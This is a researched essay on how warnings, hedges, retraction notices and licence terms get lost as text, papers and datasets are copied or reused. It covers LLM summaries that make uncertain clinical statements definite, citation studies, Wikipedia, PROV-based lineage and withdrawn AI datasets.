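Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested longer documents. They marked 9,184 statements in 1,200 clinical texts with one of five levels of certainty, from a condition that is clearly absent to one that a doctor has only planned to check for. Three models then wrote a summary for the next clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Of the statements the models kept, 34 to 46 percent stayed at their original level, 38 to 45 percent became definite, and about 2 percent became more cautious.

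Of every 100 statements in the source texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's clinician summaries left out about 50, kept 23 at their original level of certainty and made 19 definite. An omission can be harmful in a hospital, but it doesn't give the next reader a false claim to build on.

Adding an instruction to preserve uncertain wording raised the share of statements that kept their level of certainty to between 43 and 63 percent. Models seem able to recognise caution even when they fail to preserve it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini to name the level of certainty in a single statement, it was right 78 percent of the time.

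These rates look much worse than those of Belem and colleagues, who found changes in 2 to 5 percent of sentences when the same five models rewrote or summarised the findings sections of radiology reports. However, Belem's team averaged over every sentence it could match to the original, including many plain observations, whereas Du's team counted only statements with a listed cue and preferred documents with many kinds of cue. About 35 percent of Du's statements were also clear denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so Du's rates do not measure hedges alone. Du's rates are probably the better guide to text full of tentative conclusions, and Belem's to routine reports. Belem and colleagues had also not validated their method for whole documents against human judgments.

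People drop caveats too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which journalists and others overstated about 30 percent of scientific findings when reporting them. They also ran their own judge on human-written news sentences about the same findings. Certainty had changed in 23.9 percent of these, compared with 44 to 75 percent of the models' news versions. The comparison is not controlled, because journalists may have known more about a study than the single sentence given to the models, but it suggests that the models were not simply copying the average habits of science journalism. A chatbot can also produce a new version whenever a reader asks.

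### What three copies do to a missing label

Label loss changes what a missing label means. Take a feed in which 40 percent of items are unsound and 90 percent of the unsound ones carry a warning. Each time people copy the items, half of the remaining warnings disappear. In general, if c is the original coverage and s is the share of labels that survive each copy, coverage after n copies is

cₙ = c × sⁿ

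The table puts this into the formula for the chance that an unlabelled item is unsound.

| Copies | Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled item is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6% |
| 1 | 45% | 27% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 34% |
| 3 | 11% | 37% |

After three copies, coverage has fallen to about 0.11 and an unlabelled item has a 0.37 probability of being unsound, almost the same as the 0.40 if nobody had labelled anything. A reader who assumes that every label survives would put this probability at 0.06, underestimating the risk by a factor of six. Even a careful reader has no good way to correct for this, because a screenshot doesn't show how many copies came before it.

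Labels can then do more harm than good. For the hypothetical reader who trusts labels completely and expects 90 percent coverage, this happens at the second copy, when actual coverage drops below 36 percent. The 11 percent left after the third copy is also below the break-even coverage in all three experiments that measured both effects, though those figures probably overstate the harm where labels are rare. The harm will be largest for people who are used to a well-labelled feed and expect the same of whatever a friend forwards.

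The loss of half the labels at each copy is an assumption, and real rates vary widely by carrier. The Washington Post's test amounts to a total loss of signed metadata in a single upload. Claude Haiku 4.5's five medical paraphrases suggest that roughly 90 percent of labels survive each copy. At that rate, coverage after three copies would be 66 percent, and an unlabelled item would be unsound with probability 0.19.

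However, the formula understates the damage from lost hedges. A picture without its caption gives no indication of its reliability, so the reader has to infer it. But when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", the reader sees a definite diagnosis that the original writer never made. Even a reader who knows that labels go missing has no reason to suspect that a hedge was removed.

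## What retraction notices do to later citations

Scientific papers can also lose their warnings as copies spread, but citations show how often people reuse a paper after a journal has retracted, or formally withdrawn, it. According to *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022), the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, accepts these grounds for retraction: clear evidence of misconduct or honest error, duplicate publication, plagiarism and unethical research. A journal that suspects one of these but cannot prove it should publish an *expression of concern* instead.

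A retraction is one of the strongest status labels. The notice is official and permanent, and its readers are mostly researchers, who are more practiced than the general public at looking up sources. It should therefore deter reuse more than a milder label such as "unverified" would.

### How many papers cite retracted work

The number of papers that cite retracted work has grown quickly. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, searched 12.2 million articles from 2005 to 2024 for references to papers that journals had already retracted. They found 674 articles with such a reference in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. They report a rise from 0.18 to 1.69 percent of the field's articles, although their totals work out at 1.4 percent for 2024. Over the 20 years, the references appeared in 7,225 journals.

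There are now many more retracted papers to cite, so this growth does not show that notices have become less effective. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counts 13,210 papers with a first retraction notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year. Reference lists have also grown, with Cabanac and Weber-Boer's totals implying an average of 23 references per article in 2005 and 34 in 2024. Even in 2024, only about one reference in 2,200 was to an already retracted paper.

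### What would have happened without the notice

To measure the effect of a notice, researchers have to estimate how many citations the paper would have received without one. Citations usually rise for a few years, peak and then decline. Kühberger and colleagues cite an average delay of two to four years between publication and retraction, so a notice may arrive while citations are still rising or just as they start to fall. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore miss a real effect or attribute to the notice a decline that would have happened anyway.

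Studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that median citations fell from 4 before retraction to 1 afterwards, but some of that fall may be due to the articles getting older. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that the median number of citations received since retraction was 1 after six months and 23 after 66 months, and suggests that retraction did not reduce citations. But these are running totals, which cannot fall, so the increase does not show whether the notice had an effect.

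Kühberger and colleagues compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with papers chosen at random from the same journals and years. The retracted papers' yearly citations per paper fell from 4.85 before retraction to 1.93 afterwards, while the others' rose from 3.88 to 4.73. The retracted papers received 67 percent fewer citations than the roughly 5.9 a year they would have received if their citations had grown at the same rate as the others'.

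Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, reached a similar result for 677 retracted biomedical papers. They used the papers published just before and after each one as controls, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), and found that retraction reduced annual citations by 65 percent.

An earlier study by Neale and colleagues had found no significant difference between retracted papers and controls. Furman offered an explanation in the comments on the Scholarly Kitchen article. Neale's team had compared the number of citations after retraction, whereas Furman's had compared the change in each paper's citation rate. Papers that journals later retract tend to start with more citations than their neighbours. Suppose one such paper gets ten citations a year, its neighbour gets five, and retraction halves the first paper's rate. Both papers then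 get five a year, so comparing later counts shows no effect. *The Retraction Penalty* addresses this by using controls with a similar citation history up to the year of retraction.

Mohasel Arjomandi's study of 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 also found that they received more citations than their controls before retraction, about 1.3 times as many in each of the preceding five years. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that.

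*Assessing the impact of retraction* used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend predicted, to study monthly citations of 218 retracted clinical trials over the two years before and after retraction. Citations fell by 22.9 percent in the month after retraction and then by a further 1.9 percent a month relative to the expected trend, which implies about half the expected number after two years. The size of the immediate drop is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4 to 38 percent. Matched unretracted trials showed no significant fall.

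The table compares the four estimates. Those for Kühberger and for Mohasel Arjomandi allow for the retracted papers' early lead, using the averages above.

| Study | Retracted papers | Comparison | Fall in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | 677 | Neighbouring papers | 50% in the first year, 72% by the tenth |
| Kühberger and colleagues | More than 3,000 | Same journal and year | 67% on average over up to five years |
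| Mohasel Arjomandi | 11,788 | Same journal and year | 49% in the first year, 64% in the second |
| *Assessing the impact of retraction* | 218 | The papers' own earlier trend | 23% in the first month, about 51% after two years |

These studies used different methods but fairly consistently found that retraction cuts citations by half to two-thirds within a few years. The true effect may be somewhat smaller. As The Scholarly Kitchen notes, some papers may attract early citations because people are arguing about whether they are right, and those citations might have stopped even without a notice. The effect may also vary by field. *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) found no average drop in citations of retracted humanities papers.

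The official notice seems to matter in itself. Kühberger and colleagues observe that a failed replication affects a finding's citations much less than a retraction does, if at all.

### A study that found almost no effect

Hugo Studd and colleagues (2026) found that citations to 172 clinical trial papers by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way, whether or not the journal had attached a notice. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* reports that the team had raised concerns about all 172 papers with the journals in 2019. Journals had since retracted 23, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached other notices to 41, leaving 70 with no notice.

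The delay before retraction probably explains part of this result. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were peaking and about to fall anyway. Any effect of a notice would appear only as a steeper fall, which is hard to detect with 23 retracted papers.

The choice of controls may also have hidden an effect. Kühberger and colleagues cite evidence that a retraction reduces citations of the same author's other papers, and *Retractions* found that papers on related subjects lose 5 to 10 percent of their citations. If researchers became wary of all Asemi's trials, citations would have fallen both for the trials with notices and for those without.

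These explanations are not fully convincing. *Assessing the impact of retraction* found that citations fell immediately by 48.2 percent for authors with many retractions, but only gradually for other authors. Asemi has many retractions, so by that pattern his papers should have lost citations quickly.

Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that the result applies more widely. Studd's team replies that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. That makes one publisher's poor notices a less likely explanation, but something about this author or field could still explain the result. The larger controlled studies are better evidence about retractions. But Studd's team also studied expressions of concern and found little sign that they work. These notices are closer to the label "unverified" because they report an unresolved doubt.

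### Late notices and obscure papers

Even an effective notice cannot undo earlier citations. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that retracted biomedical papers had received an average of 12.9 citations before the year of retraction, 2.7 during it and 6.2 afterwards. If the notices had prevented 65 percent of later citations, there would have been about 17.7 without them. The notices would then have prevented about 11.5 of 33 total citations, roughly a third. Community Notes on X have the same problem over hours instead of years. Online attention fades sooner than citations do and has usually died away before a retraction arrives, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (2022).

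Kühberger and colleagues found a larger effect when journals retracted papers early. Papers retracted within two years of publication went on to receive 70 percent fewer citations than their controls, compared with 52 percent fewer for papers retracted after that.

News of a retraction also has to reach people who might cite the paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tests a model in which the news travels by word of mouth. Each person in the model has either never heard of a false finding, believes it, or knows that it is wrong. People pass on the news only to those who already believe the finding, since it means little to anyone else, and they eventually stop, so some believers never hear it. The news spreads best when many people know the finding, so the model predicts that famous papers are easier to retract than obscure ones.

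Memon and colleagues compared 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. Retracted papers that had been cited more beforehand lost more citations afterwards. They mostly lost a larger share too, though some of the differences between groups were not significant. Their retractions also got more attention online. By the same reasoning, a correction to a little-read AI-written manuscript may spread poorly because few people have any reason to mention it.

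*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations rose more after retraction for papers with heavy news coverage than for papers with none. Some people who cited the retracted papers may have wanted to criticise them, and others may never have seen the notice.

### Are the remaining citations critical?

Citing a retracted paper to warn readers does no harm. Some other uses are defensible. A journal may retract a paper because of a dispute over authorship, which does not make the findings wrong. Furman points out that people also cite retracted work only to show that a line of research exists.

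Few later citations mention the retraction, however. Hsiao and Schneider collected 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of retraction, and only 722, or 5.4 percent, mentioned the retraction. In the humanities study, 2.25 percent of citing works did so. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes an analysis by John Budd and colleagues in which 78 percent of citations were passing mentions in background sections that implied the work was valid. Another 16 percent relied more substantially on the retracted paper, usually in the methods, findings or discussion, without mentioning the retraction.

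The objection is stronger for notorious papers. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. Of 502 citations from 2011 to 2018, 360 acknowledged the retraction. A rise in citations of a famous retracted paper is therefore weak evidence that people still believe it.

Automated tools may miss much of this criticism. Kühberger and colleagues report that Scite, a website that classifies citations, marked only eight citations of Wakefield's paper as contrasting with it. A citation can acknowledge a retraction without disputing the findings, but the gap between 360 and eight is too large to accept Scite's count without checking it.

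Some people who cite retracted work may not care whether it is sound. Papers from *paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated papers, often cite one another. Mohasel Arjomandi found that 0.27 percent of biomedical papers with one retracted reference were themselves retracted over about the next three years, compared with 0.035 percent of papers with none. The odds were still about three times as high among papers from the same journal and year. But very few of the papers that cited retracted work were retracted, so fraud is unlikely to account for most of these citations.

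### Notices that readers never see

Many citing authors probably never see a notice. Mohasel Arjomandi checked retracted papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, should have marked, and found that it had flagged 88.8 percent of them. Someone who relied on PubMed would have missed about one in nine retractions. A paper's page on the journal's own website may not show the notice either. Kühberger and colleagues found that the web page for a paper *Science* retracted in 2007 still did not mention the retraction in 2022. The notice appeared only when a reader downloaded the PDF. Researchers had cited the paper 232 times before its retraction and 1,192 times after.

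Notices can also fail to carry over from one system to another. Studd's team says that the publishers Springer Nature and Thieme posted many of their notes about Asemi's trials on web pages but did not get them into the indexes that researchers search. A reader commenting on the same Retraction Watch article describes downloading the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from the database Web of Science. The retractions appeared only in the "article type" field, which did not trigger the retraction alert in the reference manager EndNote.

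Copies on people's own computers are harder still to update. Phil Davis, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen article, found many retracted papers on university and laboratory websites and looked for others in researchers' personal collections. He remarks that people have little incentive to recheck a paper after downloading it. Preprints may not show a retraction either, because the retraction of the published version has to be linked back to the earlier manuscript. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* raises this problem.

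A more visible label might not be enough to stop people from citing retracted papers. In the ophthalmology study, retracted papers with the word "retraction" in their title had a median of one later citation, the same as those without it. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that some people cite a paper without checking its current record.

In *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, Woo and Walsh examined 103,245 citations of 2,123 retracted papers, using software to measure how far each citing paper's subject was from the retracted paper's. Citations made after retraction were more likely to come from distant fields, especially when the retracted paper had appeared in a prestigious journal. Woo and Walsh think this happens because authors working outside their own field judge a paper by its journal's reputation, sometimes without reading it. They conclude that changes by institutions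 may work better than more visible labels.

### RetractoBot

If researchers cite retracted papers because they don't know about the retraction, telling them directly might reduce those citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article* with RetractoBot, which emails people who have cited a retracted paper. They randomly assigned 15,921 retracted articles published since 2000 either to have emails sent to their past citers (7,958 articles) or to have none sent (7,963).

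RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails between January 8 and February 7, 2024, about 31 for each article in the first group. The researchers waited three months, so that papers already in press could come out, and then counted new citations from May 8, 2024 to May 7, 2025.

The emails had no significant effect. The mean citation rate was 0.007 lower in the email group (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). If these figures are citations per article over the year, even the largest reduction in the interval is about one citation for every 18 articles.

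Of 15,667 email recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6 percent had not already known about any of the retractions in their email. The share among all recipients may be lower, because there was only about one answer for every 16 emails and people who were surprised may have been more likely to reply. Some respondents had probably cited the paper before its retraction, when there was no notice to see.

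The trial emailed past citers but counted new citations by anyone. If past citers made one in ten new citations and the email stopped half of those, total citations would fall by only 5 percent. The trial did not report how many new citations came from people who had received an email. Woo and Walsh's findings suggest that many came from researchers in other fields, who may never have cited the paper before.

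Timing may also have hidden some of the effect. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication in medical journals. If a paper with that delay came out before mid-September 2024, it had already been submitted when the last emails went out, so its authors had probably finished their reference list. About four months of the year in which the researchers counted citations fell before mid-September.

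Articles in both groups of the trial already had retraction notices, so it also did not compare labelled papers with unlabelled ones. DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference software with retraction alerts may already be reducing citations of retracted articles. Some people who received an email may also have started to check all their references, which would have reduced citations in both groups and made the emails look less useful than they were.

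The null result is therefore good evidence that writing to a paper's past users does little to protect its future users within a year. It is much weaker evidence about warnings that people see while adding the reference. The people about to reuse an item are mostly not its previous users, so a warning has to reach each new user.

### Medical reviews and guidelines

A passing citation may do little damage, but a retracted trial can change the result of a medical review. A *systematic review* gathers the studies on a question, and a *meta-analysis* combines their numbers into one estimate. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for meta-analyses that had used any of 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews, of which 324 (38.3 percent) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted.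 Prescrire, a French medical publisher, describes a smaller analysis in which the figure was 13 of 50.

The other 523 reviews appeared before any of the retractions, so their authors could not have seen a retraction label on the trials. Some of the 324 reviews may also have been finished before the notice appeared.

Xu and colleagues reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses and recalculated them without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4 percent and changed by more than half in 15.7 percent. Statistical significance changed in 16.0 percent. Meta-analyses with fewer trials were more likely to change.

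The researchers then found 157 medical guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews with the most serious changes. For example, eight trials in a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery suggested that droperidol caused about as much dizziness as a placebo. Journals have retracted all eight, so no evidence remains for that comparison. A 2014 guideline cited the review when it called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established".

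Xu and colleagues estimate that each retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, and each review about three guidelines. But the first figure applies only to the 312 trials that entered any meta-analysis, and 157 guidelines for 68 reviews is closer to two per review. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a reply to the study, adds that removing the trials changed the direction or significance of only about a fifth of results. A guideline may also cite a review without using the affected part. In the same 2006 review, the comparison of droperidol with another drug, granisetron, no longer showed a difference once the retracted trials were removed, but the guideline had not used that result.

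Authors often don't correct their work after being told that it relies on a retracted trial. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues emailed authors, and in some cases journal editors, about 86 reviews and guidelines that had used any of 27 retracted trials. The researchers judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of about half of these publications, in most cases substantially. They received replies about 44 of the 86. A year later, only nine had corrections.

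Emailing three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40 to 62 percent but did not produce more corrections. The size of the likely error made no difference either. At least one email went out about every publication in the trial, so the trial cannot show how many corrections the emails caused. But most errors remained after someone had pointed them out to the people best placed to fix them. Leaving a retracted paper out of a new reference list takes almost no effort, whereas correcting a published review takes work and can embarrass its authors.

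### Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles also often cite retracted papers for years without a warning, even though anyone can correct an article at any time. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the editing history of 900 English articles. They classed 71.6 percent as problematic, because an editor had added them either before the retraction or after it without a warning in the text. These citations lasted for a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning.

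The 71.6 percent overstates the share that misleads readers today, since it includes citations that editors later corrected. Of the 1,181 citations, just over half were added before the retraction, about a fifth after it without a warning, and just over a quarter after it with one, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. So when editors cited a paper that had already been retracted, they mentioned the retraction about six times in ten, far more often than the 5.4 percent in biomedical papers, perhaps because Wikipedia often covers retracted papers as controversies. The larger problem is citations that were added before the retraction and that nobody goes back to check.

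The median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Correction was faster on pages with more editors. It took longer for papers with more academic citations, although Memon and colleagues found that such papers lose more citations in the scientific literature. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may be slower to question a well-established paper.

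Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, points out that less than 0.1 percent of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites are retracted. Shi replies that the share is low because retractions are rare, not because editors avoid bad papers. The articles with uncorrected citations had more than 250 million page views by October 2024, though many readers will not have reached the relevant sentence. Search engines and language models also draw on Wikipedia, so its errors can spread further.

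A program called RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against a database of retractions and flags the retracted ones. Shi and colleagues did not count these flags as corrections, because they appear mainly in the reference list at the bottom of the page, where many readers never look. Their count therefore understates how many citations have a warning. But the claim in the article stays the same until an editor rewrites it.

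## How data lineage carries a warning to derived work

Researchers had to search for the medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. Data lineage records what people and programs made from each item, so finding derived work can become a routine query. It can also pass on a status label, so that a report based on an "unverified" table is marked "unverified" too.

### The PROV model

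W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out PROV, a standard vocabulary for lineage records. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, develops technical standards for the web. In PROV, an *entity* is any item, such as a dataset or a chart. An *activity* is a process that uses entities or generates new ones, such as drawing the chart. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The main relations between them are these:

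| Relation | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to its input | Drawing the chart used the dataset |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that made it | The chart came from the drawing |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to an agent | An analyst did the drawing |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier entity | The chart depends on the dataset |
| wasRevisionOf | a new version to an old one | The corrected dataset replaces the first |

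Together the records form a graph in which each arrow points from an item to an earlier one it depended on. These relations don't show whether anyone has checked an item, so anyone who wants to track that has to add it as an attribute.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) follows an invented newspaper article about crime, with a chart that a company's analyst made from government data. A blogger suspects an error in the chart. She traces the article back through the chart and the analyst's work to the government dataset, which lacks figures for one area. The agency issues a revised dataset and the analyst draws a new chart. The times in the records show that the correction took a little over a day, but that the wrong chart had been in circulation for about a month.

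The blogger could trace the error to its source with only the records along one path, because each organisation had recorded what it used. The agency would find it harder to warn everyone who had used the faulty data, since its own records don't list later uses. Those are recorded by the chart company, the newspaper and the blogger, who had already quoted the article. Finding everything an error has reached therefore requires searching everybody's records. A company can arrange this within its own systems, but it is much less likely on the open web.

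### An unchecked table and the work built on it

Suppose an AI system copies sales figures from scanned invoices into a table, and nobody checks the table against the invoices. An analyst combines the table with a checked list of regional populations to draw a chart. A colleague puts the chart into a report with some checked interviews, then makes slides from the report. Someone else uses the table for a budget forecast, and another person uses only the population list for a staffing plan.

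A simple rule would give each derived item the lowest status among its inputs:

| Item | Direct inputs | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | AI table (unverified), population list (checked) | Unverified |
| Report | Chart, interviews (checked) | Unverified |
| Slides | Report | Unverified |
| Budget forecast | AI table | Unverified |
| Staffing plan | Population list | Checked |

The person reading the slides has never seen the table, but still gets the warning.

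Now somebody discovers that the AI system misplaced a decimal point throughout the table. To find what this affects, a program starts with a set that contains only the table, adds every item derived from a member of the set, and repeats until it finds nothing new:

A₀ = {table}

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ plus every item derived directly from a member of Aₙ

The first round adds the chart and the forecast, the second adds the report, and the third adds the slides. A fourth round adds nothing, so the search stops. The staffing plan never enters the set. Since the records also list the agents, the program can notify whoever made each affected item.

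The search finds items that *may* be wrong. The report's account of the interviews, for example, is still sound, and its main conclusion may not depend on the chart. More detailed records, such as ones with a separate entity for each column of the table, would narrow the search but take more work to keep.

Affected items still have to be corrected after they are found. In PROV, a corrected table is a new entity, and the old chart stays linked to the faulty table until somebody redraws it. If a program drew the chart, it can run again with the new table. The report's author has to reread the text and decide what still holds. Most review authors in medicine had not done this kind of work a year after hearing about a retracted trial.

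### The weakest-input rule

The rule in the example is that a derived item is only as verified as its least verified input. This is an upper limit, because a person can draw a wrong chart from a perfect table. A stricter version also counts the step that made the item, so a summary by an unreliable program stays unverified even if its source is sound.

The rule's main problem is that it marks too much. Suppose that a share p of source items are unverified, and that a derived item depends, directly or through other items, on n sources picked independently. The chance that it gets the mark is

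P(marked) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of sources unverified | 5 sources | 20 sources | 50 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If only one in 20 of an organisation's sources were unverified, 92 percent of its reports that draw on 50 sources would carry the mark, and people would soon ignore it.

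The mark also hides large differences in risk. If one in ten unverified items contains an error, a report with one unverified source has a 10 percent chance of drawing on an error. With 50 unverified sources, the chance is more than 99 percent, though both reports get the same mark. Listing the unverified sources, for instance "depends on one unchecked table of invoice figures", would be more useful and would also show the reader what to check.

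A workable rule therefore has to let people clear an item. With the order failed, unverified, checked, from lowest to highest, it could be

status(item) = the higher of (a) the result of a direct check on the item, and (b) the lowest status among its inputs and the step that made it

An item that nobody has checked directly takes its status from its sources and the steps used to derive it. For example, a chart and a forecast may both be built from an unverified table, and a report may use the chart. If an accountant confirms the chart against the company's audited sales, the warning can be removed from the chart, and also from the report if its author used the chart correctly. The table and the forecast remain unverified. If the accountant checks the table first, every item that depends on it can lose its warning, provided that the later steps were reliable, so it usually makes sense to start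 with the unverified item that has the most work built on it. Formal proofs are the extreme case of clearing an item by direct check, because once a proof checker accepts a proof of the right theorem, it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI system that found it was.

As written, the formula would let a favourable (b) override a failed direct check, so a failed check should always take priority. A clearance should also apply only to the version that somebody examined, and the record should include what they compared it with. If the accountant's "audited sales" came from a spreadsheet into which someone had copied the AI table, the check would have compared the table with itself. If the system records each check as an activity with its own inputs, the search that starts from the faulty table will also reach the check, and the program can withdraw the clearance.

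### Withdrawn datasets

Without such a graph, machine learning researchers have kept using datasets and their derivatives after the creators withdrew the originals. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited at least one of three collections of pictures of people, or a derivative of one. The creators of two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in April 2019 after criticism about privacy and consent. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times.

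Some of those researchers had probably finished their experiments before the withdrawal, but the data was also still easy to get. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M remained on two file-sharing and archive sites, five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models already trained on it. Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC dataset, but they did find two derived datasets that contained its images. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal. Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). A warning on the original page would have missed most of those users unless the derived datasets had repeated it.

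The original pages carried no such warning. One website contained only filler text and the other no longer loaded. Microsoft, which created MS-Celeb-1M, told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised publicly, but not through the dataset's official channels. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether people ignore labels, though it is good evidence about how data survives withdrawal. Because the complaints were about ethics, researchers who cared only about accuracy also had little technical reason to stop using the data.

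Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng and colleagues had found. But it relied on Google searches for the dataset's name, which could easily miss projects that used the data under another name. Peng and colleagues kept coming across derivatives missing from their list, and knew of no systematic way to find them all.

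### Medical models built on data of unknown origin

Recent cases from Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data, are closer to the problem of unverified AI output because the data itself may not be real. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, examines two popular tables of patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes. The tables met none of nine essential criteria for documenting where data came from, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that they contained thousands of duplicate patients and suspiciously few missing values.

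Researchers had nevertheless used the tables to build prediction models in 124 published papers, and 86 review articles had cited those papers. At least two of the models had public websites, and one paper described a model that its authors were deploying in a heart clinic. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers who investigated the tables, calls this "a kind of laundering effect", because few people who read a review go back to the data.

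Some papers gave an origin for the stroke data, but their accounts conflicted. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to the World Health Organization, and another to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. At most one of these accounts can be completely true. A lineage record that people write afterwards is also unverified, so it is much safer to have software record each input as it is used.

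People also treated the number of earlier uses as a reason to trust the data. When Barnett and a colleague raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that a July 2026 preprint justified using the stroke table because it was "widely adopted", citing a figure of more than 100 articles from the critics' own study. A lineage graph that showed how many items depend on a table, but not whether anyone had checked it, could easily have the same effect.

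The dataset that Kaggle removed was a separate collection of face pictures that supposedly showed stroke patients but included film stars. Complaints about its quality had failed, and Kaggle removed it only when a dental journal complained about copyright. The page now shows an unexplained error message, so people with a copy cannot learn from the page that anything was wrong. At least two papers published in 2026 had used the pictures.

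Derived work is hard to find without lineage, as shown by another face dataset, which supposedly distinguished autistic from non-autistic children. Kaggle had removed it by May 2022, but its creator put the files on Google Drive, and other users had posted two apparent copies on Kaggle. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that at least 90 publications cited some version. Springer Nature audited its own publications, found 38 that had used the data, and decided to retract them all. It could only alert other publishers about the rest. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* later reported that 25 articles from the engineering society IEEE had received expressions of concern, while several papers elsewhere still had not been retracted.

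### Licence terms

A software or data licence is a mark that should often carry over into whatever people make from the licensed item. Even *permissive* licences, which allow almost any use, generally require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether people did this in 28,724 chains, each running from a dataset on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. All three items in each chain had permissive licences.

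Only 2.3 percent of the datasets and 3.2 percent of the models included both the licence text and a copyright notice. When a dataset did include both, 27.6 percent of the models trained on it kept its notice. When a model included both, only 5.8 percent of applications kept the model's notice. If applications kept the dataset notices passed on by models at that same rate, about 1.6 percent of complete dataset notices would reach an application. Yet 74.2 percent of applications had the full documents for their own licence, so application developers mostly know how to attach one.

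An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), looked at the more restrictive licences that many AI models have, which forbid certain uses. Only 0.4 percent of the applications built on such models had a licence of the same type. That figure may overstate how often the restrictions are lost, because these licences generally let an application use a different licence if it includes the model's original terms.

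Under the study's own rules, 35.5 percent of the links between models and applications broke the model's licence. For the same links, the figure was 3.2 percent under a European Union compatibility table and 1.1 percent under another research team's table. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and the EU's to special AI terms that the EU table does not cover. The share of links counted as violations therefore depends heavily on which terms a checker thinks should pass downstream. Designers of a system for status labels would need to decide which labels should pass downstream before anyone could measure how well the system worked.

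The marks that disappear also tend to be the ones that would have limited what the next user could do or claim. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces models that people adapted from other models on Hugging Face, and finds that licences drift from restrictive and commercial towards permissive and *copyleft*, which requires people to share adapted versions on similar terms. Language models likewise drop more hedges than they add.

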